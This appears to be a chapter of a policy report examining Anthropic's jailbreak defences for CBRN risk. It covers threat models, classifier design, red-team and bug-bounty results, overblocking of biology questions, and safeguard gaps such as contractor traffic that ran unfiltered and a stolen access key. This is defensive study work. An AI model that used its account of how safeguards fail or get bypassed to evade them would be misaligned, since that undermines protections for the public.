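| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats well enough, and revise the map over time | Consultation with outside experts | Manage 1.2: prioritise risks |
| Defence in depth | Build layers that each catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring | Manage 1.3: respond to high-priority risks |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help | Tests during research and before release | Manage 1.1: decide whether to proceed |
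| Rapid remediation | Find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully help an attacker | Retraining classifiers on new attacks | Manage 2.3: respond to newly found risks |
| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range | Bug bounty, threat intelligence, later review of traffic | Manage 4.1: monitor after deployment |
| Trusted users | Set rules for loosening safeguards, with other controls that give equivalent assurance | Manual vetting | Manage 2.2: sustain the system's value |
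| Third-party environments | Document how models meet the other criteria on a partner's computers | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere | Manage 3.1: control third-party risks |

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. For threat intelligence, Anthropic hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

Some of the safeguards match the NIST subcategories only loosely. Red-teaming belongs mainly to the Measure function, but its results are also evidence for the release decision in Manage 1.1. Manage 2.2 concerns keeping a deployed system useful, and exemptions do this for legitimate researchers. Manage 3.1 treats third parties as suppliers, whereas a cloud company that hosts Claude also sells it to customers.

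None of the seven criteria corresponds to Manage 1.4, under which a developer documents residual risk for its customers and users, although Anthropic's public report partly does so. The counterpart to Manage 2.4, on deactivating a system, is elsewhere in the policy. If Anthropic cannot meet the standard immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as sending questions in one subject to a weaker model. If no such measure is adequate, the company must withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. That would be avoidance in NIST's sense, and Anthropic expected to need it rarely.

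The red-teaming criterion is strictly worded but has no pass mark. The policy does not specify how many hours testers should spend or how much access they should have. Anthropic says a sensible pass mark depends on how well it can monitor the system and how fast it can fix jailbreaks. The criteria therefore can't be judged one at a time, since a company that patches very quickly could tolerate a classifier that fails more often. This is sound engineering, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic has failed any single criterion.

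Outsiders have little information for judging two criteria, because Anthropic kept the details of its threat models and its documentation on third-party environments internal. It had good reason to withhold the threat models, since a detailed list of the most promising routes to a biological weapon would help an attacker. But withholding them also prevents the public from checking the premise on which the rest of the argument depends.

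### A novice who needs weeks of help

Anthropic has published an outline of a likely attacker, who has some scientific training but is not an expert, and who wants a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The company developed its threat models with advice from the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and from a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that obtaining such a weapon would take weeks or months, require considerable knowledge and skill, and often fail at one or more bottlenecks.

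A novice would therefore need to ask the model dozens of questions over that time. If an experiment failed in the third week, the novice would have to describe what went wrong, try the model's suggestion and report the next failure. A jailbreak that worked only in the first week would no longer help.

The standard therefore concentrates on what Anthropic calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak is highly effective if the model's answers remain detailed and correct. Jailbreaks can be more or less universal and more or less effective. One that makes the model get important quantities wrong, for example, would be much less useful to a novice.

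The threat model also determines what the protections leave out. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new measures did not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also noted that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. For these other weapons, Opus 4 relied much more on its training to refuse. Anthropic later defended its focus on biology by arguing that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This is a fair reason to deal with biology first, but a less persuasive one for regarding the standard as met for CBRN weapons as a whole.

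The most doubtful assumption concerns how long a novice would use the model. A novice might get a detailed plan in one long session and then carry it out alone over several months. Anthropic said it had no confident view of how likely this was. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. The classifiers should still block many of the questions in such a session, but the company was less sure how much this would reduce the risk.

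### How Anthropic read the standard

"Robust to persistent attempts" is open to interpretation. Anthropic took the phrase to require identifying the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help someone acquire and use a CBRN weapon, and putting significant obstacles in those paths. It counted only the harm that AI would add beyond what attackers could do with the tools available in 2023. It set no numerical target for risk.

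Anthropic's main reason for not using a numerical estimate of expected deaths was that it would be largely guesswork, because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted CBRN attacks. The company also cited the standard's original purpose, which was to end the situation at the time of the commitment, when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of its policy, one that would require it to guard against every path to harm, including very unlikely ones, and another that would require its safeguards to be 100 per cent effective against the threats it had identified. It argued that the policy's provisions on monitoring and rapid remediation make sense only if some defences will fail. It also thought that the burden of such strict requirements would outweigh their benefits and conflict with the policy's commitment to proportionate measures.

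This is a reason not to require perfection, but Anthropic could still have required more than "significant obstacles". For example, it could have required that a skilled red team need at least a certain number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, or that public jailbreaks be available on no more than a certain share of days. Neither rule depends on knowing how many terrorists will try. Anthropic reported red-teaming hours and estimated availability, but it made neither figure a condition of release. Its reading is also weaker than the standard's ordinary meaning, because a persistent attacker can still overcome a significant obstacle.

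The AI RMF permits a qualitative standard. Under Measure 2.3, an organisation may measure its assurance criteria "qualitatively or quantitatively", and under Measure 1.1 it should document the risks that it cannot measure. Anthropic did so openly and published the interpretations it had rejected, so others can disagree with it. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer both makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and helps decide whether a model has met it.

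### The argument for sufficiency and the seven threat variants

Anthropic listed seven ways in which an attacker might get sustained or significant help despite the safeguards:

1. The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that is publicly known.
2. The attacker discovers a private one.
3. The attacker gets a private one from somebody else, for instance on the black market.
4. The attacker exploits a trusted user's exemption, by passing the vetting or stealing an approved customer's access key.
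5. The attacker steals the model's weights and runs a copy without safeguards.
6. Somebody else steals the weights and makes such a copy widely available.
7. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that add up to serious help.

Anthropic considered public jailbreaks the most important route by far. Without classifiers, they would also be the easiest, because effective universal jailbreaks were widely known for most AI models at the time. Anthropic expected them to be rare for Opus 4. Its red-teaming suggested they were hard to find, and it thought few people would look for them because the classifiers blocked only a narrow range of subjects and legitimate researchers could apply for an exemption. If one did appear, Anthropic expected to notice it through the bug bounty or its threat intelligence and fix it quickly.

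It judged the other six variants unlikely. A private jailbreak would be useful for weeks only if the attacker found it well before the bounty hunters, hobbyists and professional red-teamers also looking for it. A black-market seller would also have to keep it from anyone who might report it for a reward, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection. To steal the weights, an attacker would have to defeat the separate Security Standard.

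Each of these arguments is plausible on its own, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the probability that at least one of the six routes would work. If, for illustration, each route independently had a 3 per cent chance of working for a determined attacker, the chance that at least one would work would be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.97⁶). Because an attacker can try several routes, individually unlikely ones can still add up to a substantial risk.

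The list was also incomplete. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) drew this from the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker, and Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have been hired. The closest of the seven variants is the abuse of a trusted user's exemption, but these contractors had not gone through Anthropic's vetting for exemptions.

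The layers also failed together, because a setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but concluded that similar unknown problems were now more likely. The episode is stronger evidence of a weakness in Anthropic's threat modelling than a new jailbreak would have been, because the company had expected jailbreaks and planned for them.

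### One day in five to ten

Anthropic's argument for sufficiency contains one numerical forecast, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". Anthropic considered a jailbreak "publicly known" if someone could readily find it with an internet search.

The protection this gives depends on how long the attacker needs help. As an illustration, call a day "open" if such a jailbreak is available, and assume that days are independent. If *p* is the share of open days, the chance of at least one open day in 30 is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. The bottom row of the table shows the chance that a project needing help on ten different days could get it within the same 30 days.

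| Over 30 days | 1 day in 10 open | 1 day in 5 open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected open days | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of at least 1 open day | 96% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least 10 open days | 0.05% | 6% |

An attacker who needs a working jailbreak on only one day is almost certain to get it within a month. One who needs ten such days will probably fail, although the chance of success is more than a hundred times higher at one end of Anthropic's range than at the other. The safeguards are therefore strong against the novice in Anthropic's threat model but weak against someone who can collect a complete plan in one session, because that person could prepare the questions in advance and wait for a jailbreak to appear.

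Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, it works until Anthropic fixes it, so the days on which the safeguards are open would tend to come in runs rather than independently. The company said it could often fix jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days, but that more fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months. If the open days in a year all came in one stretch of 36, still about 1 day in 10, a 30-day period chosen at random would have only an 18 per cent chance of including an open day, but a 13 per cent chance of including at least ten. Long gaps are therefore much more dangerous than scattered ones under Anthropic's own threat model. The average alone does not distinguish between them, so a limit on the longest gap would be a better test.

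The calculation also assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as one without safeguards. Anthropic tested this with one jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The second group did significantly better than the others. The third did about as well as the first, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems.

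Encouragingly, this means an open day may be worth much less than the table implies. But the trial had only eight people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model as much as this one did.

By February 2026, the forecast for public jailbreaks looked cautious. Anthropic knew of none that had been publicly available since it launched the new classifiers and bug bounty in May 2025. Its threat intelligence had found none in private spaces either, but the company could not tell whether none existed or its contractors had failed to get into the right places. The jailbreaks found through the bounty and outside red-teaming took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. The 1-in-5-to-10 estimate does not cover private jailbreaks, so the lack of known public ones is little evidence of how long a secretive attacker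 could have kept access.

### Residual risk and who accepted it

Anthropic's safeguards are mitigation under Manage 1.3 for the attacker the company was most worried about. The model went on sale, and a catastrophe became less likely because effective public jailbreaks went from common to rare. The safeguards do little about the other component of risk, the size of the harm, because a classifier would not make an outbreak smaller once somebody had a working pathogen.

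The size of the reduction is much less certain. In the ISO-based formula for residual risk, *r* × (1 − *e*), Anthropic declined to estimate *r*, the risk before treatment. The fraction removed, *e*, varies with the attacker. Under the table's simple assumptions, that 1 day in 10 is open and that the attacker would otherwise always have succeeded, *e* is more than 0.999 for a project that needs ten days of help but only about 0.04 for one that needs a single day. Describing both risks as "mitigated" without stating this difference would be misleading, and Anthropic did say that its protection against short interactions was weaker.

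Anthropic therefore accepted some risk even with the safeguards in place. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the safeguards met the standard. Before going ahead, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, but they did not need approval from either. This arrangement fits NIST's expectation that executives take responsibility for deployment risks, and it left two people inside the company to decide whether to accept the risk.

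They also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Between reviews, Anthropic promised to watch for changes in the threat model, the availability of jailbreaks and the reliability of its access controls. If a change materially weakened its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer was to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic did not specify in its public report how many open days, or how long a gap, would count as outside the accepted range, although the monitoring criterion called for it to define such evidence in advance.

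By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" at least one of the original layers, its later review of traffic, because the results were not actionable enough. That month, the company rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) but kept the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4's more capable successors. It rated the catastrophic risk from its models helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". After discovering the contractor gap, it raised its assessment of February's risk to "low", The Next Web reported. The new rating does not show how much higher the risk was than Anthropic had thought.

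## Input and output classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard depended on universal jailbreaks being rare and hard to find. Most of its evidence came from tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The tests show that the method stops most people who try to defeat it, but they are less informative about the filters that protected Opus 4 at launch, because the largest tests used other versions of the filters.

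### How Anthropic builds and runs a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content a model may and may not produce. Its constitution for chemical weapons permits high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted list, a classifier would not learn where the boundary lies and would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

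The researchers turn this list into a working classifier in four steps:

1. **Write examples.** A language model with no training in refusal writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. **Vary the examples.** Automated tools translate and rephrase them, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks.
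3. **Add ordinary material.** Contractors supply harmless questions and answers, so that the classifier sees plenty of text it should let through.
4. **Train the classifier.** The researchers take an existing language model and train it to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples from it.

The original design uses two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the prompt passes, the main model starts to answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.

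Let *s*ₜ be the score after token *t*, and *τ* the developer's chosen threshold. The system cuts the answer off at the first token where *s*ₜ > *τ*. Because the cutoff depends on the highest score so far, not the average, a long harmless opening can't offset a dangerous passage later. The drawback is that a single score wrongly above *τ* cuts off a harmless answer.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a random tenth of the prompts from their first red-teaming exercise. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts, and refusal training lowered that rate only to about 14 per cent. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent.

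### The private exercise

For that exercise, Anthropic recruited red-teamers through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated over two months. Each tried to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of key details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

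The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, but none matched its full detail on more than five. When the researchers pooled each participant's reports, the most successful participant reached full detail on only six questions.

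This is strong evidence that the method can work, but the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version from smaller models, with a constitution covering only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. When the paper came out, the evidence for this version came from automated tests rather than from the thousands of hours people had spent attacking the prototype.

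None of the 183 active participants succeeded, but if they were a random sample of equally determined attackers, a true success rate of up to about 1.6 per cent would still be consistent with that result at the 95 per cent confidence level. The result also depended on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. An attacker whose project depended on easier questions would face a weaker defence than the overall result implies.

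### The public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an online research summary, reports the results of a week-long public challenge that Anthropic opened in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. They needed 50 hours on average, and each needed at least 33.

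Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer, which a novice could not do. Yet Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report cites all four as evidence of how much effort a universal jailbreak takes. Four successes among 339 people is a rate of 1.2 per cent, or 0.3 per cent if only the universal jailbreak counts. Both rates are low, but once one person publishes a jailbreak, others can use it, so for public jailbreaks the time until the first success matters more than the success rate.

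The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got quick feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to learn whether they were right. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally try to fix a weakness once it found one. But a real attacker could work for much longer than seven days.

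Even a good jailbreak needed further work on each new question. Participants who had already answered seven questions spent at least three more hours on the eighth. This extra work would slow down the novice in Anthropic's threat model, who needs answers to dozens of questions over several weeks.

### Tests of the release candidate

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to deploy. It counted a test item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

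| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a public set of virology questions | 72.3% |
| Material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had produced harmful detail | 98.3% |

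The two public sets leave out the most dangerous questions, so Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything in them. The last two rows measure robustness more directly. About 30 of the 10,000 transformed prompts got through. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1 per cent of the bug-bounty attacks. The new system reduced the share that got through from 6.9 to 1.7 per cent.

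These are good results against known attacks, but a skilled attacker will look for new ones. A system's blocking rate is also only loosely connected to its resistance to universal jailbreaks. The older system missed about one in 15 of the bug-bounty attacks, yet none of the red-teamers who had attacked it found a universal jailbreak.

The main limitation, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust than those tested in the private exercise and the public challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic also expected jailbreakers to improve as they gained experience with classifiers, which few companies used at the time. The public challenge was about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones.

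Internal teams, outside partners and bug-bounty participants attacked versions closer to the final product. They found several jailbreaks, most of which produced much poorer information than an unguarded model would have, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. It didn't publish the number of testers or the hours they worked. Outsiders therefore have much better evidence about Anthropic's method than about the classifiers it released in May 2025.

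### How much a jailbroken answer helps

Classifiers can reduce both the likelihood and size of a harm. Blocking a request makes an attacker less likely to get the help they need. If the attacker gets through but receives an incomplete or wrong answer, the harm may also be smaller. For example, someone following poor instructions might make less of a chemical agent, or a weaker one. With a pathogen that spreads from person to person, poor instructions would mostly make the project more likely to fail, and if it succeeded anyway, the outbreak could be just as large.

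Anthropic has three kinds of evidence that jailbreaks make answers worse. One comes from the public challenge, where the average detail scores of passing jailbroken answers, summed over the eight questions, were about 69 per cent of the unguarded model's. On one question, though, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 points against 4.4. Most of the jailbroken averages were barely above the pass mark because participants moved on as soon as they passed, so more patient attackers might have obtained more detailed answers.

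The second kind of evidence comes from a science benchmark in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested Opus 4 on very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74 per cent correctly in normal use, 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32 per cent under another. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers found the gap between the two jailbreaks worrying because it suggests that attackers can develop new ones that do less damage to the model's answers.

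The third kind is the trial in which novices planned how to acquire an infectious virus. Those with a jailbroken model did about as well as those with only internet search, while those with an unguarded model did significantly better. Participants could spend up to 16 hours, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a fixed list of criteria. Anthropic had checked that the jailbreak tool produced relevant answers about virology, so a broken tool is unlikely to explain the jailbroken group's result.

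With eight people in each group, a standard statistical test would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.5 standard deviations, at which the average member of one group would outscore 93 per cent of the other. For a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large, the chance falls to about one in three. The trial is therefore good evidence that an unguarded model helped novices a great deal and that this jailbreak lost much of that help, but weak evidence that the jailbroken model gave no help at all. The trial tested only planning, not laboratory work.

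The loss of detail protects people less the more an attacker can do with a partial answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of *N* steps, in which the attacker gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time and a partial one 40 per cent of the time. They base these rates on their most successful red-teamer. To simplify further, suppose a detailed answer always gets the attacker through a step. If a partial answer never does, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If a partial answer works half the time, the chance of completing each step rises to 80 per cent, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 11 per cent. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, an assumption that a universal jailbreak would undermine because it works on most steps at once.

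### The classifiers of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues describe a new classifier design that Anthropic had developed by January 2026. The old input and output classifiers each judged one side of the conversation, and red-teamers had found answers that looked harmless unless read together with the question. The researchers replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the question. It was more robust but needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair.

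They brought the cost down by screening in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It costs almost nothing to run because the main model has already done most of the computation. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, the system also runs an exchange classifier and combines the two scores:

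*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers attacked four versions, again with eight questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Computing cost, old pair = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
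|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The practical version from 2025 added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the main model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 per cent on Opus 4.

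The gain in robustness is less certain. The rate of high-risk jailbreaks per query fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, but the last figure depends on a single jailbreak. If the newest system had been as weak as the old pair, red-teamers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns, and the systems protected different models.

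Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the old pair of input and output classifiers got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours of work. Bounty participants found none that did so against either two-stage system. Opus 4 also launched with input and output classifiers, so the results for the old pair are relevant to its original release.

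However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The bounty had therefore made that system look stronger than it was against the most capable attackers. Anthropic tested the version with a probe through the same kind of bounty, and participants found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, so that result is reassuring mainly about less expert attackers.

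### The cost of false refusals

The strictness of a classifier affects everyone who uses the model. The 2025 prototype refused 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. An improved CBRN version refused about 1.74 per cent, and the version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the existing refusal rate. Anthropic noted that the 0.38-point increase could be due to chance, given the sample of 5,000 conversations.

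Anthropic describes the newest system's 0.05 per cent refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent rate of its original classifiers. The old pair in the table refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the newest one. The measurement on real traffic came from a "shadow deployment", in which the system scored a month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

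A few users can also face frequent refusals even when the average rate is low. If 1 per cent of conversations concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent means that the system refuses 5 per cent of conversations about biology. The rate can be higher still for specialists. On one set of graduate-level biology questions, Anthropic recorded a false-alarm rate of 17.9 per cent for a classifier used in its research.

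Anthropic accepted much more overblocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passed these questions to a less capable model instead of simply refusing them, a step Anthropic calls a "fallback". The company had deliberately set a wide "safety margin", meaning that the classifier blocked requests that were probably harmless in case some were not. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the overblocking became a running joke.

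In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its tests, mostly on everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change, so the public cannot tell whether the residual risk rose.

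In NIST's terms, Anthropic mitigated the risk of releasing Fable 5 as a whole and tried to avoid the risk from its biology skills by withholding nearly all of them from the public. This did not fully avoid the risk, because the model still had those skills and a jailbreak that defeated the classifier could reach them. A developer that uses a classifier to block an entire subject therefore still has to estimate how often the classifier fails.

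Anthropic also uses a safety margin in its cybersecurity classifiers. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, the next version after Fable 5, because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch, though the safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Traffic that bypasses the classifiers

A classifier reduces risk only if it runs properly. In the private exercise, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded from their later work that faults in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

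A much larger gap of this kind occurred on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the biological classifiers did not run for 11 months. In a second failure on the same platforms in the spring of 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, The Next Web reported. For about two weeks, the models they could access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

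Gaps like these limit how much a better classifier can help. Suppose a classifier stops 99 per cent of the harmful requests it checks, but 5 per cent of harmful requests arrive by a route it does not cover. It then stops about 94 per cent of all harmful requests. Improving it to 99.9 per cent would add less than one percentage point, while closing the gap would add almost five. If attackers learned which route was open, the share of harmful requests arriving that way would rise far above 5 per cent.

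## Finding and patching jailbreaks after release

A classifier that stops nearly every attack on release day may stop fewer a month later, because attackers keep trying new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep repairing their safeguards while a model is in use. They find a jailbreak, judge how serious it is, train a classifier to recognise it, check that the new version does not block too many harmless requests, and deploy it. This process reduces risk more when it is fast and when the repair also stops close variants of the jailbreak.

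### Discovery and the price of a jailbreak

Anthropic's bug bounty reveals a new jailbreak only if the finder reports it, and threat intelligence reveals one only if somebody shares or advertises it. Offline monitoring reviews past conversations with classifiers that are too slow or expensive to run live. It can catch a jailbreak that the finder keeps secret, but Anthropic had de-emphasised this layer by February 2026.

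The bounty also lets Anthropic test its monitoring. Because Anthropic knows the participants are attacking the system, it can check how many of their successful attacks the offline classifiers flag.

In May 2025, the bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of the CBRN classifiers, with higher payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The amount matters because a finder can also sell a jailbreak or post it online. Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

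That rate applies only to people who succeed. If Anthropic had paid the maximum bounty to each of the four people who completed its public challenge in February 2025, participants would have earned an average of about $28 an hour over their combined 3,700 hours. Someone who doubts they will succeed may therefore earn more elsewhere. Anthropic said it would track the number of active participants and look for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and that it might raise the bounty in response. A higher bounty won't persuade an attacker who wants a jailbreak for personal use to report it, but it may motivate someone else to find the same weakness first.

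### Deciding which jailbreaks matter

Anthropic chooses its response to a jailbreak based on whether the jailbreak is widely known, how universal it is, how good its answers are, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. By these criteria, a public universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers could justify a crude fix that blocks many harmless requests, while a private one that produces vague answers could wait for a more precise fix.

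People can disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but the company said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A second disagreement led Anthropic to take Fable 5 out of service. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available to selected partners. The controls took effect on 12 June, three days after the launch, and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models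 for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

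Anthropic argued that the industry needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, so that developers would know which to fix first and governments would know when to act. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners. The scale has five levels, from "none" to "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

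- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level. Otherwise, reviewers add up the scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, for example. The rating depends heavily on which existing tools reviewers compare the jailbreak with. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other AI models, including some recent ones, and on that comparison the Amazon finding would rate at or near the lowest level.

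OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes similar plans. The company said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system and would investigate new findings through a round-the-clock response programme. It did not say whether the rating system would be the one Anthropic had drafted. Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours.

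### Retraining on variants

Anthropic retrains its classifiers using a method from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), described in *Rapid Response*. They noted that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They measured how well a defence recovers after a failure instead of looking for one that never fails.

Their method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes many imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, a step the researchers call "jailbreak proliferation". They then train an input classifier to distinguish the imitations from harmless requests.

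The researchers tested this on three language models and six kinds of attack. After the classifier had seen one example of each kind, the success rate fell by an average of 99.6 per cent for new attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions, which the classifier had not seen. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both sets, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier without imitations, and about 1.3 per cent when they generated up to 1,000 for each kind.

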